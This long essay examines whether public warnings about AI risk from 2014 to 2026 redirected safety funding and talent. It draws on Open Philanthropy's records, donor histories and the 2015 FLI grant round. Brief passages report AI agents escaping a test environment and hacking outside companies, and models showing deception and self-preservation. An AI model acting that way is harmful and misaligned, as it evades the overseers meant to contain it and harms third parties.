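# Did public warnings about AI change where safety money and talent went?

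## The warnings, the field before them, and what would count as an effect

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In early 2014, only a few small non-profit institutes worked on it. That year and the next, some of the world's best-known scientists and business leaders said publicly that advanced AI could be dangerous, perhaps to everyone alive. More open letters followed in 2017, 2023, 2025 and 2026, and over the same years AI safety became a field with large funders, company teams and government institutes. Some of the warnings probably contributed to that growth, but AI itself also improved enormously in the same period, and a small group of donors cared about the subject before any celebrity mentioned it.

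### The warnings

On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in The Independent (*Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*) that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on how to avoid the risks. The University of Cambridge (2014) fairly described the article as a call for more research, although the four didn't propose a research programme or say how much money was needed. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than themselves and should solve this problem before building one.

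Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps international, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). In an interview aired on 2 December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Bill Gates said on Reddit on 28 January 2015 that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", as Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported. Neither Hawking in that interview nor Gates called for any specific action.

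The organised part of this first wave was much milder in tone. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded the year before with Tegmark among its leaders, brought AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in law, economics and ethics to Puerto Rico. The goal was to identify promising research directions (Galef, *January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). An open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), followed on 11 January. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", drawing on fields from economics and philosophy to computer security, and attached a document of examples. Signing did not require accepting any claim about extinction or any call for a pause or a law, and the letter's strongest language about danger was "potential pitfalls". This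 helps explain why the signatories included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the president of the main American association of AI researchers (AAAI), and Yann LeCun of Facebook, alongside Bostrom, Hawking and Musk.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered researchers again in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, where they drew up the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). One principle is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Most of the others concern conduct. For instance, developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety, and they should put strict controls on systems that improve themselves. The principles include no means of enforcement.

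The second wave began in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reported that Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and hundreds of others signed it on 29 March. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research, which was now one item near the end of a long list.

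Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers explained in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the worry. They did not request any specific measure.

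Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates a new, stronger demand from FLI to 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories were a far more political group than the earlier ones, and included both the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

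On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He also gave an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or very roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of staff, based on LinkedIn totals. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

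The most recent warning, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, is aimed at one company. The Center for AI Safety led its release on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while trading on a reputation for safety. The statement had over 1,000 names by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signatories urge people to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power, but they do not ask for research or a particular law.

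| Warning | More research | Rules or oversight | Slowing or stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawking and co-authors, May 2014 | implied | no | no |
| Musk, October 2014 | no | yes | no |
| Hawking, December 2014; Gates, January 2015 | no | no | no |
| Open letter, January 2015 | yes | no | no |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | yes | voluntary | no |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | yes, among much else | yes | at once, for six months |
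| Extinction statement, May 2023 | no | no | no |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | no | a ban | yes, for superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | on tools for a slowdown | international, with US support | only as a later option |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | no | no | no |

The January 2015 letter is the only one of the open letters that is purely a request for research. This makes it the easiest to check, because one can look for the research. The extinction statement is much harder to check because its signatories asked for so little that almost any later policy can pass for a response to it.

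### The field in early 2014

Two organisations had worked on the problem for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first intending to build a friendly AI themselves. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, dates from 2005. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of these early years, and describes close ties to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology. Those ties probably hurt researchers' chances with university hiring committees. Two more groups were new, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, launched in 2013, and FLI. When Hawking and his co-authors looked for serious work on the risks in May 2014, they named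 these four groups. AI companies and computer science departments were doing almost no work labelled AI safety, though AAAI had convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009, and a small literature on machine ethics existed.

The field looked this small partly because of how it was labelled. Computer scientists had long worked on security and on formal methods (mathematical proof that a program does what its designers intended), and the signatories of the 2015 letter counted both as relevant. The 2014 field is sizeable if it includes that work but tiny if it includes only work on controlling very capable AI, so any growth rate measured from 2014 depends heavily on which definition is used.

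The people giving the warnings also had ties to the institutes. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on CSER's advisory board when they wrote their article. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) names Musk as an adviser too. Tallinn, already a funder, co-founded both CSER and FLI. So the first wave of warnings came partly from the small field itself, whose members recruited famous people or were already famous. Money that reached the field afterwards may have come because of what these people said in public, or through private connections that would have existed without any newspaper articles.

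### What an effect would be

A warning has an effect if things turned out differently from how they would have turned out without it. The imagined world without the warning is the counterfactual, and the effect is the gap between the two:

effect = what happened − what would have happened without the warning

Suppose a foundation gave $5 million to safety research in 2016 but would have given $4 million without the warnings. The warnings then account for $1 million, even if the foundation's staff quote Hawking throughout the announcement. If the foundation would instead have given the same $5 million in 2018, the warnings moved the funding forward by two years. That could still matter a good deal, since researchers who start earlier can train others earlier, but it is a much smaller effect than creating the field.

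A warning could plausibly lead to a result by three routes. The shortest is through donors, when a rich person reads the book or hears the speech, becomes worried, and gives money. This leaves a record of dates, sums and sometimes the donor's own explanation.

Respectability among researchers takes longer to have an effect. A doctoral student who wants to study how to control advanced AI needs a supervisor, somewhere to publish and a job afterwards, and in 2013 all of these were hard to find. A letter signed by senior people makes entering the field less risky. It probably helped that AAAI's magazine printed the text, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows. But any resulting papers and careers would appear years later, after much else had changed.

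The remaining route is through governments and companies, where officials or executives may respond to warnings by founding a safety institute, hiring a team or writing rules. They can spend far more than a philanthropist, but their decisions also have many more competing explanations, including commercial interest and ordinary politics.

Warnings can also harm their own cause. Mowshowitz, who signed the extinction statement, declined to sign the pause letter but was at first glad it existed. By October 2025 he thought he had been wrong. In thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he argued that the pause letter had weakened the extinction statement two months later, and that opponents had used the letter for years to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI. He offers no measurement, so this is one participant's judgement.

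The main difficulty is that progress in AI is a confounder. It drives both the warnings and the movement of money and talent into safety, so the two can rise together even if the warnings have no effect. The 2014 article cited self-driving cars and a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as reasons for concern. The pause letter came four months after the release of ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million users by January 2023, according to Murray (2023). The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed a run of startling news. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists an unreleased Anthropic model that found long-hidden flaws in widely used software (April), Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of its code (June), and OpenAI's admission on 21 July, a week before the letter, that its AI agents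 had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. An official who decided in August 2026 to fund safety work could have been responding to the letter or to the hacking.

A warning prompted by progress in AI can still have an effect. If the news led scientists to speak, and their warning moved donors, then the warning had an effect unless the donors would have drawn the same conclusion from the news alone. One reader of *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online post announcing the May 2023 sentence, credited ChatGPT with making it acceptable to say that AI could be very capable, and the statement with making it acceptable to talk about extinction. We can check this by seeing whether talk of extinction jumped at the end of May 2023 rather than the previous November.

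Donors' wealth is another confounder. *Timeline of AI safety* puts Tallinn's grantmaking, much of it for AI safety, at $15 million to $20 million in 2021. It attributes this large increase mostly to a rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, combined with a pledge he had made in 2020. No famous open letter appeared in either year.

### Attention, money and research capacity

Much of the disagreement about whether the warnings "worked" comes from people measuring different things. Attention is the easiest effect to get. Signing a letter takes a minute, and the January 2015 letter went from about 70 signatories to more than 4,000 in a week, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015).

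Money committed to AI safety often takes several years to reach researchers, and some may never arrive. Musk's $10 million for FLI was public before the institute opened applications on 22 January 2015, when none of the money had yet paid for research. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, began funding AI safety in 2022 and collapsed with the exchange that November, leaving its projects unsure of their future. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute, launched in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Counting the whole grant in 2019 makes spending look too high that year and too low in the next four.

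Research capacity is the people, organisations, funding and training routes that can keep producing research after attention fades. A postdoctoral researcher who spends a two-year grant on AI safety and then returns to speech recognition has produced some papers, perhaps good ones, but has added little capacity. If the same person gets a permanent post and takes on students, the grant may still be leading to new research ten years later. Relabelling also complicates the count. A formal-methods group that writes "AI safety" on an application for a project it was going to do anyway adds to the totals for grants and papers without adding any safety research.

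## What funders and leading researchers say changed their minds

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, left the fullest record of how a large donor came to fund AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, published his opinions as they developed, including that AI safety was a poor place to give. His statements from before, during and after the first wave are dated, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. In 2016 Open Philanthropy also published his long account of how his thinking had changed, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

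### Waiting for the experts

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and Open Philanthropy later grew out of it. That same year, Karnofsky met people who told him about Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments and about MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He was fascinated, and he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off (GiveWell, 2010). He also said that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

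Karnofsky took the risk seriously four years before Hawking or Musk said anything about it. According to the 2016 Open Philanthropy document, he held back mostly because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He felt unqualified to judge the arguments himself, and he assumed that ideas with so little support probably had a serious flaw that the right expert could point out.

The Institute's staff tried to supply endorsements. In an interview with GiveWell (2011) that February, they named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and said that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal without finding one. Karnofsky answered that talking to Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind. The two spoke on 10 May and published an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in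 double digits" and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky replied that none of them knew anything about bombs, and that people who understand so little may be no help to the bomb squad. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call and thought that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply to whatever people ended up building.

The call did not persuade Karnofsky. A year later, in May 2012, his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. The objection that later proved most important was that the Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool in his sense because it works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driver to decide. An agent would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Since nearly all existing software worked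 as a tool, he expected advanced AI to work that way too, which would make it much safer and make much of the Institute's theory irrelevant. He also had complaints about the organisation, including a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

One heading in that essay was "Lack of impressive endorsements". Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had supported the Institute, but Karnofsky had seen no statement on record from either man agreeing with its specific arguments, and he wrote that clear statements from them would shift his views somewhat. This is unusually good evidence for how warnings can work, because Karnofsky wrote it two years before the first wave, when he was not yet a funder, so he can't have invented it afterwards to explain a decision.

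### The investigation and the book

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know more people who worked in AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no interest in MIRI's questions or were afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them. These colleagues did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk, which started to undermine his assumption that experts had a good rebuttal.

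Karnofsky and his colleagues began a "shallow investigation", their term for a brief look at a possible cause, in January 2014. Open Philanthropy's write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists conversations with three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon on 19 February, Stuart Russell of Berkeley on 28 February and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State on 28 April. All three were before Russell, Hawking and their co-authors published their article on 1 May. In June, before *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky asked in writing whether the lack of activity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or just a lack of action. He guessed the latter, and hoped to make the cause a priority if he was right.

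He was therefore already leaning towards AI safety when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, but he calls its publication and the reaction to it his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been arguing "without much success", though clearer and more careful. He strongly expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

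The reaction to the book mattered to Karnofsky because it could help explain the experts' earlier silence. Either they had strong counterarguments that they weren't sharing, or they had never really thought about the problem. If they had a good rebuttal, a prominent book on the subject should have prompted someone to produce it. In the Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky says he instead saw a good deal of praise, some of it from public figures, and criticism that he found weak. Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving a machine goals that match what people want. None of the AI researchers whose criticism Karnofsky saw used anything like his own distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

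By his own account, Karnofsky had known the argument for seven years and changed his mind because of who was now making it and how other people responded. Yudkowsky was a self-taught writer at a charity that Karnofsky thought badly run, while Bostrom was an Oxford professor. This suggests that a warning can persuade a donor even if it contains nothing new about AI. But the messenger's effect is hard to isolate, because Bostrom's version was also better written and AI had improved since 2012. The messengers who counted most were AI researchers. Karnofsky mentions public figures once, and most of his list covers what researchers said or failed to say. Hawking's and Musk's fame may have helped the book get attention, but Karnofsky wanted to hear from people who built AI systems.

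### Puerto Rico and the meaning of a signature

Open Philanthropy's staff paused their investigation of AI risks to wait for a conference that FLI was planning on the subject. They sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to the conference, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. In a March 2015 post, Open Philanthropy called it "a major update". The open letter had made it fairly clear to the staff that a wide variety of relevant experts saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could already begin.

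The staff knew how mild the letter was, however. In the write-up of their shallow investigation, they said they were unsure whether the signatories thought losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. If the signatories did, this was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without a public disclaimer, which suggested to Open Philanthropy that leading researchers weren't paying attention, and this was also a reason for concern.

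Both readings lead to the same conclusion, which is a little suspicious because it means a signature could only make the staff more worried. The inference makes more sense as a test of Karnofsky's old assumption that strong counterarguments existed. A researcher who had a strong argument against the whole idea would probably have declined to sign a letter that linked to a document mentioning it, or raised the argument at a three-day meeting on the subject. Karnofsky did not regard the letter as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*, but he concluded from it and from his colleagues' reports of the conference that the counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. By early 2015 he thought the subject had no real experts, and that nobody had thought harder about it than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

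In the March post, however, the staff ranked biosecurity, meaning protection against natural and man-made epidemics, first among the global catastrophic risks and wanted to hire someone to work on it full-time. They put AI in the next group, along with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

### A cause that might be too crowded

Elon Musk's $10 million pledge was one reason for Open Philanthropy's caution. Open Philanthropy chose causes by importance, tractability (whether money can achieve anything) and neglectedness (how little money and effort a problem already receives). According to the shallow investigation, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so Musk's pledge equalled roughly five years of their combined spending. In the March post, the staff wrote that they were unsure how to think about the cause's "crowdedness" or what would be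 left to fund, and that they planned to keep in close contact with FLI to find out.

A year later, Karnofsky described the worry more sharply, writing that whatever had convinced him might have convinced other donors too, so that the cause had stopped being promising "just as I saw the case for it". A successful warning can drive money away in this way. If Musk's pledge had discouraged Open Philanthropy from spending, say, $4 million of its own, the pledge would have added $6 million to the field rather than $10 million. Donors who care about neglectedness, as many in effective altruism do, are especially likely to react like this.

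The worry led Open Philanthropy to investigate further. During 2015 its staff looked closely at FLI's request for proposals, added $1.186 million to the grant round, and paid the researcher Daniel Dewey to map the whole field. This convinced them that there was plenty of room left. The delay was probably about a year at most, and they would have needed some of that time to learn the subject anyway. Another funder with the same doubts might have given up and would be very hard to find in any record.

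### May 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. He planned to put more senior staff time into it than into any other cause, although few grants were ready to make. By then he saw at least a 10 per cent chance that researchers would develop "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

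Crowdedness was mostly no longer a problem. Musk was now putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI, and Karnofsky was "not aware of other similarly large private funders" concerned with the risks of advanced AI. More than a year after the first wave of warnings from some of the richest and most famous people in the world, the best-informed philanthropist in the area knew of only one other donor on that scale. Governments had some interest but worked under heavy constraints, and the other individual donors he knew of were smaller or had different aims.

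Before deciding, the staff asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke with 25. About three quarters of those 25 were tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than expected, but he also said that a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably made the field look less sceptical than it was. Most of those who talked had spent little time on the question.

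He gave several other reasons for his change of mind, which have little to do with any public warning:

- **Deep learning.** As he learned more about it, and about reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), it seemed more likely that agents would be easier to build than tools, and that people would struggle to see how either one worked.
- **Shorter forecasts.** Over 2015 he came to expect transformative AI much sooner. He had previously thought that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early safety work would be useless.
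- **Trust in effective altruists.** In 2007 he thought of the people who told him about AI risk as clever but unaccomplished. By 2016 he considered them his closest peer group, and he credited them with spotting the problem early.
- **MIRI.** Its management had improved since his 2012 critique.

It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed, and Karnofsky's own emphasis varied. In the retrospective he says the most important change was in how he interpreted experts' silence. In the May post he says he had seen the cause as important and neglected for "a long time" and that his biggest reservation had been tractability. The shorter forecasts and conversations about specific technical problems both helped with this reservation. The two accounts are compatible if experts' silence was the main obstacle until early 2015 and tractability was the main obstacle afterwards. In that case the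 first wave removed the earlier obstacle, and something else removed the later one.

The social explanation is also stronger than Karnofsky makes it sound. He lists his changing social circle as a relatively minor factor, but at the time he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute. Dewey, who had mapped the field and now worked on the cause, had worked at that institute and at FLI and had been a research associate of MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI, was a research analyst at GiveWell. Karnofsky openly worried about being in an "echo chamber". In the other 2016 document he wrote that the attention AI risk had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to effective altruists. That is close to the rival explanation that a small committed network moved the money, rather than famous outsiders.

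Judging from the dates, I think Open Philanthropy would still have funded AI safety without the first wave, but later. The investigation was already under way in January 2014, the June guess already pointed towards action, and the effective altruists around Karnofsky would have kept arguing.

Karnofsky might have waited longer for a sign from AI researchers if the Puerto Rico conference had never happened. A delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a decade, though nobody can check this.

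### Tallinn and Buterin

Jaan Tallinn became interested in AI safety through Yudkowsky's writing rather than a public warning. In 2007, after selling his shares in Skype, he came across Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity". According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018), he wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings and spent most of a year reading them. Then he emailed Yudkowsky, talked with him for four hours in a café and gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000. He had also given over $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute and nearly $200,000 to help start CSER in 2012.

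Fortune (2020) reports instead that Tallinn's investment in DeepMind first made him worry. The dates count against this, since DeepMind did not exist until 2010. Tallinn also says in the May 2011 transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn) that the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. His own statement, made close to the time, deserves more weight than a magazine's summary nine years later.

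Tallinn's experience also shows that it mattered who made the arguments, even before the first wave. He said in 2018 that he had lent his reputation to arguments he believed but that came from people others did not take seriously. His example was the philosopher Huw Price, who had heard the arguments many times and started to take them seriously when someone known for practical software work did. Tallinn and Price later founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees. All this happened through private conversation, without an open letter.

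Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin is a less clear case. In July 2016 he published an essay comparing AI safety with the design of cryptocurrency systems, and thanked Tallinn for early comments. He discussed technical ideas from people around MIRI, such as how a machine told to cure cancer might kill everyone. The essay came 18 months after the January 2015 letter, so the warnings could have influenced him, but it is stronger evidence of influence from Tallinn and MIRI's ideas.

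Buterin later gave MIRI $763,970 in Ether near the end of its 2017 fundraiser (MIRI, 2018). MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced another 1,050 Ether, worth $4,378,159, or about $4,170 a coin. Both gifts followed enormous rises in Ether's price. His interest explains why he chose MIRI, and the price rises probably explain much of the gifts' size and timing.

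### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed the January 2015 letter, but neither changed his work much as a result. Both changed their work around 2023, and they mainly credit progress in AI for the change.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In interviews that month, he said he had changed his mind while studying how to run neural networks on more brain-like hardware. He had come to think that digital networks have a great advantage over brains because many copies of one model can learn different things and share them almost at once. He also pointed to GPT-4, which seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a human brain.

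Bengio had known the arguments for years but thought the danger was far off until he used ChatGPT. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to years or decades. He turned his research towards safety, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, because he said leading models were showing signs of deception and self-preservation. Its main project, "Scientist AI", is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, similar to the "tool" that Karnofsky had in mind in 2012.

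The earlier warnings may still have helped. By 2023 Bengio had a literature to read and a group of funders to approach, and LawZero's first donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and FLI. But signing a letter in 2015 was not enough to redirect these two researchers' careers, which changed course only eight years later. Their signatures also support Open Philanthropy's suspicion that people could sign that letter without thinking much about the larger danger.

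### Whose accounts are missing

We have these five people's accounts because they changed their minds or gave money. Suppose a hundred rich people read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and one became a donor. The donor might write an essay about it, while the other ninety-nine would write nothing. So we can learn from these accounts how a warning moved somebody, but not how often this happens.

Some well-known people did not change their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also signed the January 2015 letter and saw the same progress in AI as they did, but he still dismisses the idea that AI threatens human survival. Neither signing the letter nor seeing that progress was enough by itself to change an expert's mind.

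People are also unreliable judges of their own reasons. A researcher would rather say that evidence persuaded him than that his friends did, and a foundation has to justify its choices to the public. Karnofsky's dated posts are the best protection against this because they record what he believed and when, but they are much weaker evidence of why he believed it. Hinton and Bengio mostly described their changes of mind afterwards, when ChatGPT was the obvious explanation for everyone.

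## The 2015 grant round: the most direct link from a warning to research

Elon Musk's January 2015 donation to FLI provides more documentary evidence than anyone's account of their own reasons. The record includes a public letter, Musk's citation of that letter, a list of 37 grants with amounts, and an evaluation by a second funder two years later. If the first wave of warnings moved money into research, the effect should be easiest to find here.

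### From the letter to the money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its open letter on 11 January. Four days later, Musk committed $10 million to a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore giving the money. FLI's July press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives the same explanation.

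But Musk needed little persuading. He had warned about AI in public the previous October and had just attended the Puerto Rico conference (CSER, 2015). *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post inviting effective altruists to apply, credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with part of his motivation. Four days is also little time to choose a cause and decide to give it $10 million.

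The letter probably influenced when Musk gave and who received the money more than it influenced whether he cared about the subject. The choice of recipient still mattered a good deal, because FLI offered the money to researchers at any university or non-profit. Without FLI, a donor with the same worries might have given everything to MIRI or Bostrom's institute, or kept it for a company of his own.

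Applications opened on 22 January and closed on 1 March. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) that it would spend about $6 million in this first round, on research projects of up to three years and on centres for AI policy. Any project could qualify if it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI went far beyond its current abilities. It expected about half the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

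FLI also wanted to "complement, not supplement" ordinary science funding by paying for research that would otherwise not happen. It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Since this was FLI's stated aim, it is fair to ask whether it succeeded.

### What 300 applications show

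In *AI grant results* (2015), Tegmark called the response overwhelming. About 300 groups had asked for a total of about $100 million, nearly 17 times what FLI planned to give. In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Cecilia Tilli of the Future of Humanity Institute took this as a sign of "rapidly growing interest".

About 300 research leaders were willing to put their names to the subject when someone offered to pay. Two years earlier, Karnofsky had gathered that AI researchers were afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, so either that fear had faded or money could overcome it. Nobody had run a round like this before, so we can't tell from the number whether interest had grown.

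But applying took little work. The first stage required a project summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget of at most 200 words and a CV, and applicants did not need earlier publications in the area. The eligible topics included the job market, privacy and legal liability for self-driving cars, so someone could apply without any interest in controlling very capable machines. FLI gave out about $22,000 for every application it received, which is a lot of money for the work the first stage required, although finalists had to do much more.

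The later stages better show how many serious candidates there were. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter, about 75 groups, to write full proposals of up to 15 pages. Howie Lempel and Dario Amodei had read the first-stage applications for Open Philanthropy, where Amodei was a technical adviser. They thought the applications were strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's estimate had led them to expect.

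Some strong teams from leading institutions then withdrew. Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask them why, but it suspected the grants were too small to justify the work of applying. FLI had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought this might also partly explain why relatively few winners worked on deep learning, the technique behind most of AI's later progress. The existing interest was probably widespread but not deep, with dozens of groups ready to do good work rather than hundreds.

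### Who got the money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 grants on 1 July 2015. The amounts in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million, but the report gives the total as $7.1 million and FLI's web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, as $6.5 million. By the end of 2015, FLI had paid out about $2.6 million, mostly as first instalments.

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy under Bostrom. Stuart Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727 for work on giving machines the right values. FLI had originally said project grants would run from about $100,000 to $500,000, but 10 of the 32 it awarded were under $100,000. Three of those fell short by less than $2,000, so applicants had apparently taken the suggested range into account.

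Nearly a third of the money, about $2.1 million, went to Bostrom's centre, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills and has close ties to MIRI. These organisations belonged to the small network that existed before the warnings. Most of the rest went to academics in ordinary university departments, including Tom Dietterich, the sitting president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi, the president of the main international AI conference.

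The academics' projects varied widely. Dietterich wanted AI systems to notice when they met something their designers had not anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Heather Roff of the University of Denver studied what "meaningful human control" of a weapon would involve. Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford, worked on how to make the transition to an AI economy go well. Only some of these projects would count as AI safety under a narrow definition.

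### The extra $1.186 million

Musk contributed up to $6 million to this round, and FLI had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. This made short projects awkward to fund. If FLI gave $100,000 to a one-year project, it had $100,000 less for longer projects in the first year. Because longer projects usually asked for the same amount every year, $100,000 would go unspent in each of the next two years.

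Open Philanthropy's money did not have this restriction. Around May it told FLI that it planned to give at least $1 million, and its representatives attended the panel's final meeting in late June. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to pay for every proposal in the panel's strongest group. Lempel also helped applicants spread their budgets over three years so they could use Musk's money.

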